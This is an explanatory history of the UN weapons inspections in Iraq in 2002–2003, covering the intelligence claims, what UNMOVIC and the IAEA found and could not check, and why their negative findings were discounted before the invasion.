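# Iraq 2002–2003: why inspectors' negative findings were not believed

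## What was Iraq accused of in 2002, and who was sent to check?

In the autumn of 2002 the United States and British governments accused Saddam Hussein's Iraq of keeping chemical and biological weapons and of rebuilding a programme to make nuclear ones. The United Nations Security Council sent inspectors, who worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003 and found no chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Iraq had not had chemical or biological weapons for about a decade, but the two governments still believed it had them. On 19 March the United States began the invasion, with British, Australian and Polish troops taking part.

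The quarrel was by then nearly twelve years old. It went back to the terms on which the Gulf War of 1991 ended.

### The duties of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The UN Security Council set the terms of the formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, passed on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of all its chemical and biological weapons, the laboratories and plants used to develop and make them, and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and to hand over any nuclear material it held that could be used in one. All of this had to happen under international supervision. Iraq first had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. Inspectors would then check the declaration on site, and they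 could also visit places Iraq had not declared.

The burden of proof therefore lay with Iraq. It had to show that it no longer had banned weapons, and a lack of evidence would count against it. Iraq had a lot of money at stake, because the embargo on its exports, mainly oil, would end only once the Council agreed that it had done everything required of it. Destroying weapons in secret also broke the terms. Iraq admitted doing this in March 1992, when, according to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, it revealed 89 ballistic missiles and a quantity of chemical weapons that it had never declared, and said that it had destroyed most of them on its own the previous summer.

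The Council assigned inspections for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). It assigned nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose regular job is to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

### Seven years of inspections and four without

Between 1991 and 1998, the two bodies carried out several thousand inspections of more than 1,000 facilities, according to *Iraq*, a background report for the US Congress (Squassoni, 2003). Inspectors destroyed 38,500 munitions, 480,000 litres of chemical agent and 1.8 million litres of precursors, the chemicals used to make it. They also uncovered a nuclear programme in 1991 and forced Iraq to admit to a biological one in 1995. Both went well beyond what Western intelligence agencies had suspected.

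By Squassoni's figures, inspectors could not establish what happened to about 31,600 chemical munitions, 550 mustard gas bombs and 4,000 tons of precursors. Such items were usually called "unaccounted for", which meant that Iraq had made or imported them, or that inspectors thought it had, and that there was no adequate proof of what became of them. An item could therefore be unaccounted for even if it no longer existed.

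Iraqi officials obstructed the work throughout, and in 1998 the arrangement collapsed. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and some of its complaints about intelligence-gathering turned out to be true. The United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999) records that Iraq stopped the disarmament inspections on 5 August, stopped everything else, including routine monitoring, on 31 October, and let the inspectors back on 17 November. Four weeks later Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised. The IAEA, however, reported the same day that it had received enough cooperation to do its own work, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. On 16 December both organisations pulled their people out, and American and British air strikes began.

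UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. A year later, in December 1999, the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC, which took over its duties and archives. Inspectors now had to be UN employees, a rule meant to make them more independent of their home governments. Under the resolution, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, the Council intended to suspend the civilian sanctions for 120 days at a time once a new monitoring system was running and Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days. The Council put off deciding what counted as cooperation in all respects and which "key remaining disarmament tasks" Iraq had to complete. Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained.

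Iraq kept the new inspectors out. Three rounds of talks in March, May and July 2002 failed to get them in, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. For almost four years, outsiders had to rely on satellites, intercepted communications, Iraq's purchases abroad and people who had left the country to learn what Iraq was doing.

### What the American agencies claimed

The fullest statement of the case against Iraq is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. Policymakers received the classified document, and the CIA released an unclassified version a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two and found "striking differences". In July 2003 the White House released parts of the classified text, including a list in which the agencies graded selected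 judgments as high, moderate or low confidence. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces these excerpts.

| Subject | What the agencies judged | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding ("reconstituting") its programme. It had no weapon yet but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. | Moderate; the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented |
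| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons. Most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war, and mobile plants could make the agent. | High that Iraq had the weapons; no separate grade for the mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq had chemical weapons and was again making mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX. It held 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it added in the past year. | High that Iraq had the weapons; for the tonnage only "probably" (100) and "possibly" (500) |
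| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that flew further than 150 kilometres, and perhaps a few dozen hidden ones of the Scud type. | High that Iraq had banned missiles |

It is unclear how confident the agencies were in the nuclear claim. They listed the general statement that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes under high confidence, and the forecast of a bomb by 2007 to 2009 under moderate confidence. *Case Study*, the Robb-Silberman commission's (2005) account of the intelligence failure over Iraq for the US president, gives moderate confidence for the judgement that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear programme. A hurried reader could easily have thought the agencies were more certain than that. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, however, saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. It also doubted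 the main evidence, a set of aluminium tubes that most of the other agencies believed were parts for uranium centrifuges.

The chemical tonnage was an estimate of what Iraq could have had. The agencies conceded in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. The Robb-Silberman commission explains that they had worked the figure out from the gaps in Iraq's accounts, its production capacity and its estimated stocks of precursors, and, for the upper limit, from such things as the size of the stockpile before the 1991 war.

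Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) made its own assessments, and on 24 September 2002 the British government published a paper on Iraq's weapons. The British view was broadly similar but differed in some details. For example, the JIC noted that it had no definitive intelligence linking the aluminium tubes to a nuclear programme.

The Robb-Silberman commission wrote of the main claims in the NIE, "These assessments were all wrong." It credited the agencies with getting almost nothing right except the range of the missiles.

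### Who went, and what they could do

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed resolution 1441, the text of which is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The Council found Iraq already in material breach of the 1991 ceasefire, meaning a violation serious enough to put the ceasefire itself in question, and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to produce a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach, and the Council recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

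So Iraq could be found in breach of the resolution even if inspectors found no weapons. Some Council members thought gaps in Iraq's declaration were enough, while others thought there also had to be a lack of cooperation. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the resolution contained no automatic trigger for war, but added that it did not stop any state from acting to defend itself.

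UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear weapons. UNSCOM and the IAEA had divided the work the same way in the 1990s. Blix had once run the IAEA, and the two organisations got on much better than UNSCOM and the IAEA had.

The inspectors could enter any building, underground area or vehicle in Iraq, including eight presidential sites that had been under special rules since 1998. Iraq would learn of a visit to an undeclared and previously uninspected site only when the team arrived. Inspectors could halt ground and air traffic around a site so that nobody could carry anything away. They could take samples and ship them abroad, and the plan was to use more than one laboratory where appropriate. They had equipment that their predecessors had lacked ten years earlier, such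 as portable detectors for germs and specialised metal alloys. They also had radar that could detect buried structures.

Iraq also had to name everyone who had ever worked on the banned programmes. The inspectors could question these people with no Iraqi official in the room, and could take them and their families out of the country for the interviews. The inspectors also had the right to fly helicopters, unmanned aircraft and reconnaissance planes anywhere in Iraq.

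Some of this was delayed or never happened. Helicopters became available in mid-December, but the American U-2 and French Mirage reconnaissance planes didn't start flying until the second half of February. Neither organisation had interviewed anyone abroad by the time the inspections ended.

### From the first accusations to the invasion

- **26 August 2002:** US Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the collective name for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
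- **12 September:** President George W. Bush called on the UN to enforce its resolutions, and strongly implied that the United States would act if the UN did not.
- **16 September:** Iraq announced that inspectors could return without conditions.
- **October:** The US agencies completed the NIE, and Congress authorised the use of force.
- **8 November:** The Security Council passed resolution 1441. Iraq accepted it five days later.
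- **27 November:** Inspections began.
- **7 December:** Iraq handed over a declaration of some 12,000 pages, in which it maintained that it had no banned weapons.
- **19 December:** The inspectors told the Council that the declaration contained little new. US Secretary of State Colin Powell called its gaps "another material breach".
- **27 January 2003:** Blix and ElBaradei gave the Council their report on the first sixty days.
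- **5 February:** Powell presented American intelligence to the Council.
- **14 February:** Blix and ElBaradei reported again.
- **24 February:** The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution saying that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. France and Russia proposed more inspections.
- **7 March:** Blix and ElBaradei gave their last report before the war. Washington, London and Madrid put forward a text with a deadline of 17 March.
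- **17 March:** The United States gave up on a vote. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq.
- **18 March:** The inspectors left.
- **19 March:** The invasion began.

### What it means to find nothing

A negative finding is the result of looking for something and not finding it, as when an inspector searches a warehouse and sees only ordinary goods. People also call it a null result or a clean finding.

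The strength of a negative finding as evidence depends first on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have found the thing if it had been there. Someone who looks round a kitchen and sees no piano can be certain that there isn't one, but the same look is almost worthless as evidence about a lost earring. People's conclusions also depend on their priors, the probabilities they gave to a claim before the new evidence arrived. A woman who is almost sure she dropped the earring in the kitchen will reasonably go on thinking so after a quick glance at the floor.

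Some of the accusations against Iraq involved large facilities that would be hard to overlook, such as a plant with 25,000 centrifuges, the number that US intelligence agencies estimated could produce enough uranium for about two bombs a year. Mobile biological plants would be harder to find, and the agencies had written in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) that these "can evade detection". They had also stated, with high confidence, that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. Officials who accepted these judgements therefore strongly believed that Iraq had such programmes before the first inspector landed in Baghdad, and they could readily explain any search that found nothing.

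## What did the inspectors find, and what did they not find?

The inspectors found some empty chemical warheads, a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and a box of old nuclear documents. They found nothing to suggest that Iraq had continued or restarted its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. ElBaradei concluded fairly firmly from this that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme. Blix, who was responsible for the chemical and biological inspections, would say only that he had not found any such weapons and could not rule them out.

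### The size of the search

Both organisations started slowly and sped up as staff and equipment arrived.

| Reported | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2003 | About 300 inspections at more than 230 sites | 139 inspections at about 106 sites |
| 14 February | More than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites | 177 inspections at 125 sites |
| 28 February (UNMOVIC), 7 March (IAEA) | More than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new | 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new |
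| Final total | 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new | 237 inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new |

UNMOVIC had about 100 inspectors in Iraq at a time. The IAEA's teams averaged 14 people but went through more than 1,600 buildings. *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (Arms Control Association, 2003) gives UNMOVIC's final totals, taken from the report Blix sent to the Security Council at the end of May. The IAEA's final totals are in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), and its earlier counts are in Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days* and the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003).

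Inspectors already knew roughly four out of five sites from the 1990s. They went back because Iraq had had equipment and skilled staff there, and nobody from outside had seen the sites for four years. But a government that wanted to hide something would have had good reason to put it elsewhere. UNMOVIC was only beginning to look elsewhere when it had to leave. Of the about 60 sites it added after the end of February, 44 were new.

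### How they searched

The teams almost always came without warning. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the Iraqis let them in promptly in nearly every case, and inspectors saw no convincing evidence that anyone had known they were coming. Advance notice would have left the searches with very little value, because the Iraqis could have cleared the buildings first. UNMOVIC's eight helicopters could watch the traffic around a large site while a team was inside.

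At sites known from earlier inspections, inspectors worked out what each building was for and what it held. They looked for equipment that their predecessors had tagged, took samples and asked the staff what they had been doing. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had collected more than 200 chemical and more than 100 biological samples and had screened three-quarters of them in Baghdad. The results matched Iraq's declarations.

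According to some intelligence reports, Iraq was doing banned work underground. Inspectors looked for hidden basements in the buildings they visited and used ground-penetrating radar in several places. Blix told the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) that, as of 7 March, they had found no underground plant or store for chemical or biological weapons.

The IAEA could look for a nuclear programme from further away, because work with uranium tends to leave traces in air, water and soil. In December its staff took 91 samples along Iraq's main watercourses. The survey picked up radioactive isotopes that Iraq was using legally in medicine, so it had some chance of detecting a uranium plant. It would not have detected people designing a weapon on paper. A vehicle with radiation detectors also drove about 8,000 kilometres and surveyed factories, military camps and city districts, including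 42 places the IAEA had never been to.

The agency also investigated Iraq's purchasing. Customs investigators and computer specialists visited trading companies and the purchasing departments of state factories, where they copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data. They were still reading this material when the war began.

### Where the foreign tips led

About a dozen countries gave UNMOVIC information, and inspectors used much of it to choose where to go. After eleven weeks of inspections, Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, cited only one tip that had produced a find. It led inspectors to the box of nuclear documents in a private home. Other tips had led to sites with nothing banned in them. Blix did not say how many sites the tips had led to, so his account gives no success rate.

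Blix thought he had learned something from the failures too. At some of these sites inspectors found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons around the country, so activity at a depot did not have to mean chemical weapons. He applied this to one of the cases Powell had put to the Council on 5 February, in which analysts believed they could see chemical decontamination trucks at a munitions depot. Iraq had declared that depot and would have expected inspectors to visit it, and the two satellite images were taken several weeks apart. Blix said the movement could just as easily have been routine.

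Inspectors also investigated reports of mobile biological weapons plants. Their visits included a site that an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had described. They found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned work.

In March, Blix told the UN Security Council that he would rather have twice the amount of good information about sites than twice the number of inspectors. The IAEA had repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on. It got more towards the end, but what it got was still limited.

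### The finds

On 16 January, UNMOVIC's chemical experts found 12 empty warheads for 122-millimetre rockets in a bunker at the Al Ukhaidhir military stores, southwest of Baghdad. The warheads were of a type made to carry chemical agent. Iraq set up a commission to look for more, and it reported four at another depot, Al Taji. Inspectors then found two more there, bringing the total to 18.

Blix's *An Update on Inspection* (27 January 2003) pointed out that the bunker was fairly new, so somebody must have moved the warheads there in the past few years, when Iraq should not have had any. Iraq said it had overlooked them in 1991, when it had some 2,000 such rockets in store. Blix accepted that this was possible, but added that they could also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg", since several thousand chemical rockets were unaccounted for. UNMOVIC later judged that the warheads appeared to date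 from before 1990 (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003). The find was good evidence that Iraq's declaration was incomplete, but it gave very little reason to think that Iraq was still making chemical weapons.

The **Al Samoud 2**, a liquid-fuelled missile that Iraq had declared, was a more serious matter. Iraq's own test data showed it flying up to 183 kilometres, beyond the permitted 150. Iraqi officials argued that the finished version would stay within the limit. On 10 and 11 February, experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States reviewed the data for UNMOVIC and agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed 150 kilometres. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it, along with two casting chambers for making solid-fuel rocket motors, which Iraq had rebuilt after UNSCOM destroyed them.

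Iraq began destroying missiles on 1 March. Six days later it had destroyed 34, and Blix told the UN Security Council, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks." By 13 March the count was 61, according to a joint statement by the two inspection organisations, published by the IAEA (2003). Accounts of the final number differ. The Arms Control Association counts 72, while Blix said in June that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it said it had deployed. He also reported that half the warheads and almost all the engines were still intact.

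Iraq had built a missile with an illegal range and had imported 380 rocket engines for it in breach of the sanctions. But it had also cooperated with the inspectors by telling them about the missile and destroying it when they asked. The missile was not evidence that Iraq had any chemical or biological agent to put in it.

Inspectors found a box of papers in a scientist's home. Blix put it at some 3,000 pages, and UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* put it at 2,000. Many of the papers dealt with using lasers to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Iraq said that researchers sometimes take work home. In January Blix suspected that the case was not isolated and that Iraq was hiding documents in private houses. The IAEA read all the papers in the box. They concerned work done before 1991, changed none of its conclusions about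 the laser programme, and contained no evidence that Iraq had tried to resume it.

One find supported Iraq's story. Iraq had denied until 1995 that it ever had a biological weapons programme, but it now claimed that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 R-400 aerial bombs, built to deliver biological agents, at Al Aziziyah. In February 2003 the Iraqis resumed digging there while inspectors watched. The digging accounted for 104 bombs, which, with the 24 that UNSCOM had recovered earlier, made 128. UNMOVIC (2003) confirmed that liquid from two of the bombs contained anthrax DNA. So Iraq had told the truth about most of these bombs, but inspectors could not tell from the remains how much anthrax it had made or whether any was left.

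The other finds were minor. Inspectors found a litre or less of a chemical used to make mustard gas, a component of a cluster weapon, and some fuel tanks that Iraq had modified, possibly for spraying chemical or biological agents. They also began destroying about 50 litres of mustard gas, but it was in shells that UNSCOM had already found in 1997.

### The forged uranium documents

All of Iraq's known uranium that remained in the country was stored under IAEA seal. To restart a weapons programme without breaking the seals, Iraq would have needed a new supply. Several governments had given the IAEA documents that appeared to show an agreement for Niger, a uranium producer in West Africa, to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Kerr reports in *Coalition Forces Still Searching For WMD in Iraq* that a US State Department fact sheet of 19 December 2002 had already cited Iraq's supposed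 attempts to buy uranium from Niger as evidence that Iraq was withholding information.

The IAEA first asked Iraq and Niger about the alleged uranium deal, and both governments denied it. This proved little, because they would have denied a real deal too. But Iraq also described its relations with Niger in detail, and suggested that the story might have come from an Iraqi official's tour of several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999.

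The IAEA then compared the documents about the alleged sale with correspondence from various bodies of Niger's government, checking the form, format, contents and signatures. It concluded that the documents were false, and outside experts agreed. On 7 March, twelve days before the invasion, ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and the specific allegations "unfounded". Powell conceded on television on 9 March that the documents might be false. The agency called them forged in its written report in April.

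The IAEA's finding that the papers about a uranium deal were forged was stronger than an ordinary negative finding. When inspectors find nothing, a sceptic can always reply that they looked in the wrong place. That reply did not work here, because the IAEA had shown that a piece of evidence for the accusation was worthless, and no hidden site in Iraq could change that. The IAEA noted that forged papers about one deal did not prove that Iraq had never tried to buy uranium, and it intended to go on investigating, but it had found no other sign of an attempt since 1990.

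### What they could not check

Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that his inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of Iraq. More time would have closed some of these gaps, but others would probably have remained however long the inspectors stayed.

Inspectors had little success interviewing Iraqis in private. In January UNMOVIC asked 11 people for private interviews, and all of them refused to talk without an Iraqi official present or outside the offices of Iraq's monitoring agency. Three changed their minds just before Blix came to Baghdad in February. By the end UNMOVIC had requested 54 private interviews and held 14. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it had chosen, but at first they insisted on having an Iraqi observer in the room, and later on taping the conversation. By 7 March only two had agreed to speak alone and without a tape, and ElBaradei still worried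 that other Iraqis were listening in. The agency also talked to three exiles. Even the private conversations were of doubtful value because the regime, as Blix said at the UN Security Council's *4768th meeting* (2003) in June, "continued to cast a shadow" on all of them.

Iraq claimed to have few documents about the weapons it had destroyed in 1991, so the people who had destroyed them were the next best source. In February 2003 Iraq finally began to name them, starting with 83 who had taken part on the chemical side. Inspectors had time to speak to only a handful, which left a serious gap in the evidence.

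The inspectors also could not check traffic on the roads. Intelligence agencies maintained that Iraq was moving weapons by lorry, and on 7 March Blix was still hoping Iraq would help work out a system of random checks. He needed more staff for those checks and for inspecting underground sites. He was also still investigating Iraq's drones, some of which might have been meant to spread chemical or biological agents, and the range of a second missile, the Al Fatah.

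Sometimes inspectors had nothing left to measure. Iraq had moved 32 of the 228 tonnes of HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used in a nuclear weapon, that the IAEA had sealed in 1998, and declared that the material had gone to civilian uses. Inspectors checked the paperwork, visited the sites and found traces of HMX where Iraq had said they would. But no technique can establish how much of an explosive there was after it has exploded.

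Blix estimated on 7 March that the main remaining disarmament tasks would take months, even if Iraq cooperated fully. The IAEA thought it needed another two or three months.

### Why ElBaradei could claim more than Blix

ElBaradei's wording became firmer over the winter. On 27 January he reported "no evidence" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme (PBS, 2003). He expected to give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no such programme, and called those months "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003). On 7 March he told the UN Security Council that after three months of intrusive inspections there was "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revival.

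The last three words matter because a search that has barely begun can also yield no evidence. ElBaradei was now saying that his inspectors had checked the specific grounds for suspicion and that none had held up. Those grounds were the new or rebuilt buildings in satellite pictures, the alleged uranium imports, some magnets, and the aluminium tubes, which the IAEA thought were for rockets.

Blix's statements about weapons hardly changed, but his tone about Iraq did. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) told members on 9 January that inspectors had found no "smoking gun", but that this was "no guarantee" that nothing existed at other sites. He was harsher on 27 January, when he said that Iraq was cooperating on "process", by giving inspectors access, but not on "substance", because it had not explained what had become of its weapons. He added that Iraq seemed not to have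 genuinely accepted that it had to disarm. On 14 February he was milder, reporting that UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a few empty chemical munitions. He cautioned against concluding that the unaccounted-for items existed, though they might. On 7 March he said that Iraq had been doing much more since the end of January, but that this was not the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded.

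When inspectors left in 1998, the IAEA had some questions about Iraq's past nuclear work but no unresolved disarmament issues, so in 2002 it mainly had to find out whether Iraq had resumed it. Blix also had to find out whether Iraq had resumed weapons work, and he had inherited a long list of chemical and biological items from before 1991 that nobody could trace.

Nuclear programmes are also easier to check. They need uranium, specialised machinery and many trained people, and the IAEA could look at each of these. The uranium was under seal. The important machine tools that earlier inspectors had tagged were all still there. Fewer than a third of the old centrifuge staff remained at the company that had succeeded their group, and much of Iraqi industry had decayed. ElBaradei could therefore tell the Council in February, according to the United Nations, that it was possible to assess whether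 a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. Blix could not check for anthrax in the same way, because a store of it might fit in a lorry or a cellar. To show that Iraq had poured its anthrax into the ground in 1991, he needed records or witnesses, and only Iraq could supply them.

Blix also placed the burden of proof firmly on Iraq. He told the Council in January that a court may acquit someone accused of possessing illegal weapons for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must produce solid evidence that it no longer has them. If it did not, inspectors would have to report that the absence of the item was "not assured". That phrase described how far Iraq's paperwork met the Council's terms, though a listener who already believed in the weapons could easily have taken it as an estimate of how likely they were to exist.

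After the invasion, Blix put more weight on what he had not found. On 5 June he told the UN Security Council that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, or significant quantities of banned items, apart from the Al Samoud 2 missile. Inspections had not shortened the list of unaccounted-for items. But he pointed out that UNSCOM had also made no significant weapons finds in its later years, and that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed. He said Iraq had either hidden the unaccounted-for items very well or destroyed them in 1991.

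## Why did governments expect hidden weapons?

Western governments had suspected for years, with good reason, that Iraq was hiding weapons. Inspectors had uncovered a nuclear programme in 1991 and a biological one in 1995, both much larger than the intelligence agencies had thought. Iraq also could not prove what it had done with many of the weapons and ingredients it had once possessed. Between 1998 and 2002, the American agencies went from suspecting that Iraq had weapons to being almost certain, because of new evidence that was weak.

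### The nuclear surprise of 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. It had therefore promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to let the IAEA check its civilian nuclear material, a routine known as safeguards. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that twice a year the agency's staff visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha research centre. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. The agency's job was to check what Iraq had declared, and Iraq had declared nothing in the rest of the site.

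On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq. A British minister repeated this to Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The count was correct, but it could not show what Iraq meant to do with the material. In August, Iraq had started a crash programme to turn its safeguarded highly enriched uranium into a bomb, according to ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Iraq admitted this only in 1995. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee then noted that Iraq had not had enough of the uranium for a weapon, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*.

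The American agencies were wrong too. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, they also produced a more alarming estimate that a crash effort could give Iraq a crude device in six months to a year.

The first IAEA team with wider powers arrived in May 1991. Bombs had hit every important building at Tuwaitha, and the Iraqis had removed the equipment, burned records and scattered debris to hide their work. The team found no proof of a secret programme, but at another site, Tarmiya, it noticed an enormous electricity supply that did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers.

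Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. An Iraqi engineer who had defected also told the Americans about a vast set of electromagnetic devices, according to the press report *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium in machines called calutrons, which send electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. Atoms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, are slightly lighter than the others and curve more tightly in the field, so they can be collected separately. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and found them slow and inefficient, so American analysts had discounted the possibility that Iraq would use them.

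The second team went looking for the magnets. Iraqi soldiers kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by the time it got in, the equipment was gone. Three days later the inspectors arrived without warning at another camp. Two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit, and two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and declared almost 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. In September inspectors found papers on the design of a bomb in two buildings in central Baghdad. Iraqi officials would not let them leave with the papers, so the inspectors spent three days and nights in the car park.

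American analysts concluded that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". According to the Robb-Silberman commission's *Case Study*, the experience strongly influenced their later assessments.

### The biological admissions of 1995

Iraq had turned its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, into a civilian factory to hide its original purpose. UNSCOM nevertheless built a case against Iraq, based partly on its imports of about 43 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria for either vaccines or weapons. By early 1995 the evidence was overwhelming, according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). On 1 July that year, Iraq admitted making biological agents on a large scale but still denied putting them in weapons.

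In early August 1995, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment and gave UNSCOM boxes of documents, photographs and videotapes stored on his chicken farm. It now admitted making 30,165 litres of biological agent and arming 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with it. Before the 1991 war, American agencies had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres. Kamel also said that Iraq had since destroyed its weapons, but the disclosures after his flight gave governments little reason to trust anything Iraq said.

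Iraq's deceptions also damaged the inspectors' reputation. In a report circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM conceded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It had to revise favourable conclusions it had already given the Security Council, most of which it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. After 1995 it insisted on documents or physical remains as evidence.

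### How missing growth media became anthrax

Iraq could seldom prove what it had destroyed, because it had destroyed so much in secret and claimed to have kept few records. In August 1998 it demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that such a rule would make serious mistakes likely because Iraq controlled the most important information. Leaving the burden of proof on Iraq was a sensible way to run a disarmament inspection, but it meant that the list of unaccounted-for items would stay long whether or not the items existed.

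Anthrax shows how an entry on that list could turn into a stockpile. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres, nearly all of it at Al Hakam in 1990, and that it had destroyed what was left in 1991. UNSCOM checked the total against Iraq's purchases of growth media:

1. It estimated how much of the media it could not trace.
2. It assumed that Iraq had used this remainder to grow bacteria.
3. It calculated how much anthrax the remainder could have produced. The answer was 6,000 to 16,000 litres on top of what Iraq had declared, or roughly 15,000 to 25,000 litres altogether.

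This was an estimate of what Iraq could have made. Iraq would have had a hidden stock in 2002 only if it had actually made the extra anthrax, kept it when it destroyed the rest, and stored it well enough for the spores to survive. In December 2002 Blix presented a similar calculation to the Security Council and ended by asking, "is there still some anthrax in Iraq?"

In October 2002, President Bush said that inspectors had concluded that Iraq had "likely produced two to four times" the 30,000 litres of biological agents it had admitted to. He called this "a massive stockpile" that nobody had accounted for. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq* points out that the inspectors had said only that Iraq might have imported enough growth media to make such amounts. They were not sure how much media there had been or what Iraq had done with it.

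The inspectors also went further than their evidence allowed. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had reworked the figures and found that the growth media balanced to within a few per cent, although two types were still poorly accounted for. This removed much of the original argument for extra anthrax, but UNMOVIC now had another, based on the fermenters, the tanks for growing the bacteria. If Iraq had kept them running at two plants in the first half of January 1991, it could have made another 7,000 litres. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax on equipment at one of these plants, where Iraq said it had never made any. UNMOVIC also had information it considered credible that Iraq had held about this much more agent than it declared.

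Those 7,000 litres would have required only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, an ingredient of the media. This was about a third of one per cent of everything Iraq had imported, and less than the 167 kilograms that Iraq said had been lost or stolen. No accounts would have been accurate enough to rule out the use of so little. UNMOVIC recognised this and saw no point in pursuing the yeast extract further.

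UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq had held about 10,000 litres of anthrax in bulk during the 1991 war, roughly the 3,400 litres Iraq acknowledged plus the extra 7,000. It believed Iraq had moved this anthrax away from Al Hakam, and thought Iraq was unlikely to have brought it back to destroy it in July 1991, when inspectors might have arrived at any moment. It therefore stated a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres, which "may still exist". Each step was plausible, but Iraq no longer had the anthrax.

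### Other gaps in the accounts

Some of the other gaps were alarming. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might have had that many more left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and would not give it back. Iraq also claimed to have lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, and argued that the gas would have spoiled long ago. But when UNSCOM tested similar shells in 1998, the gas was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

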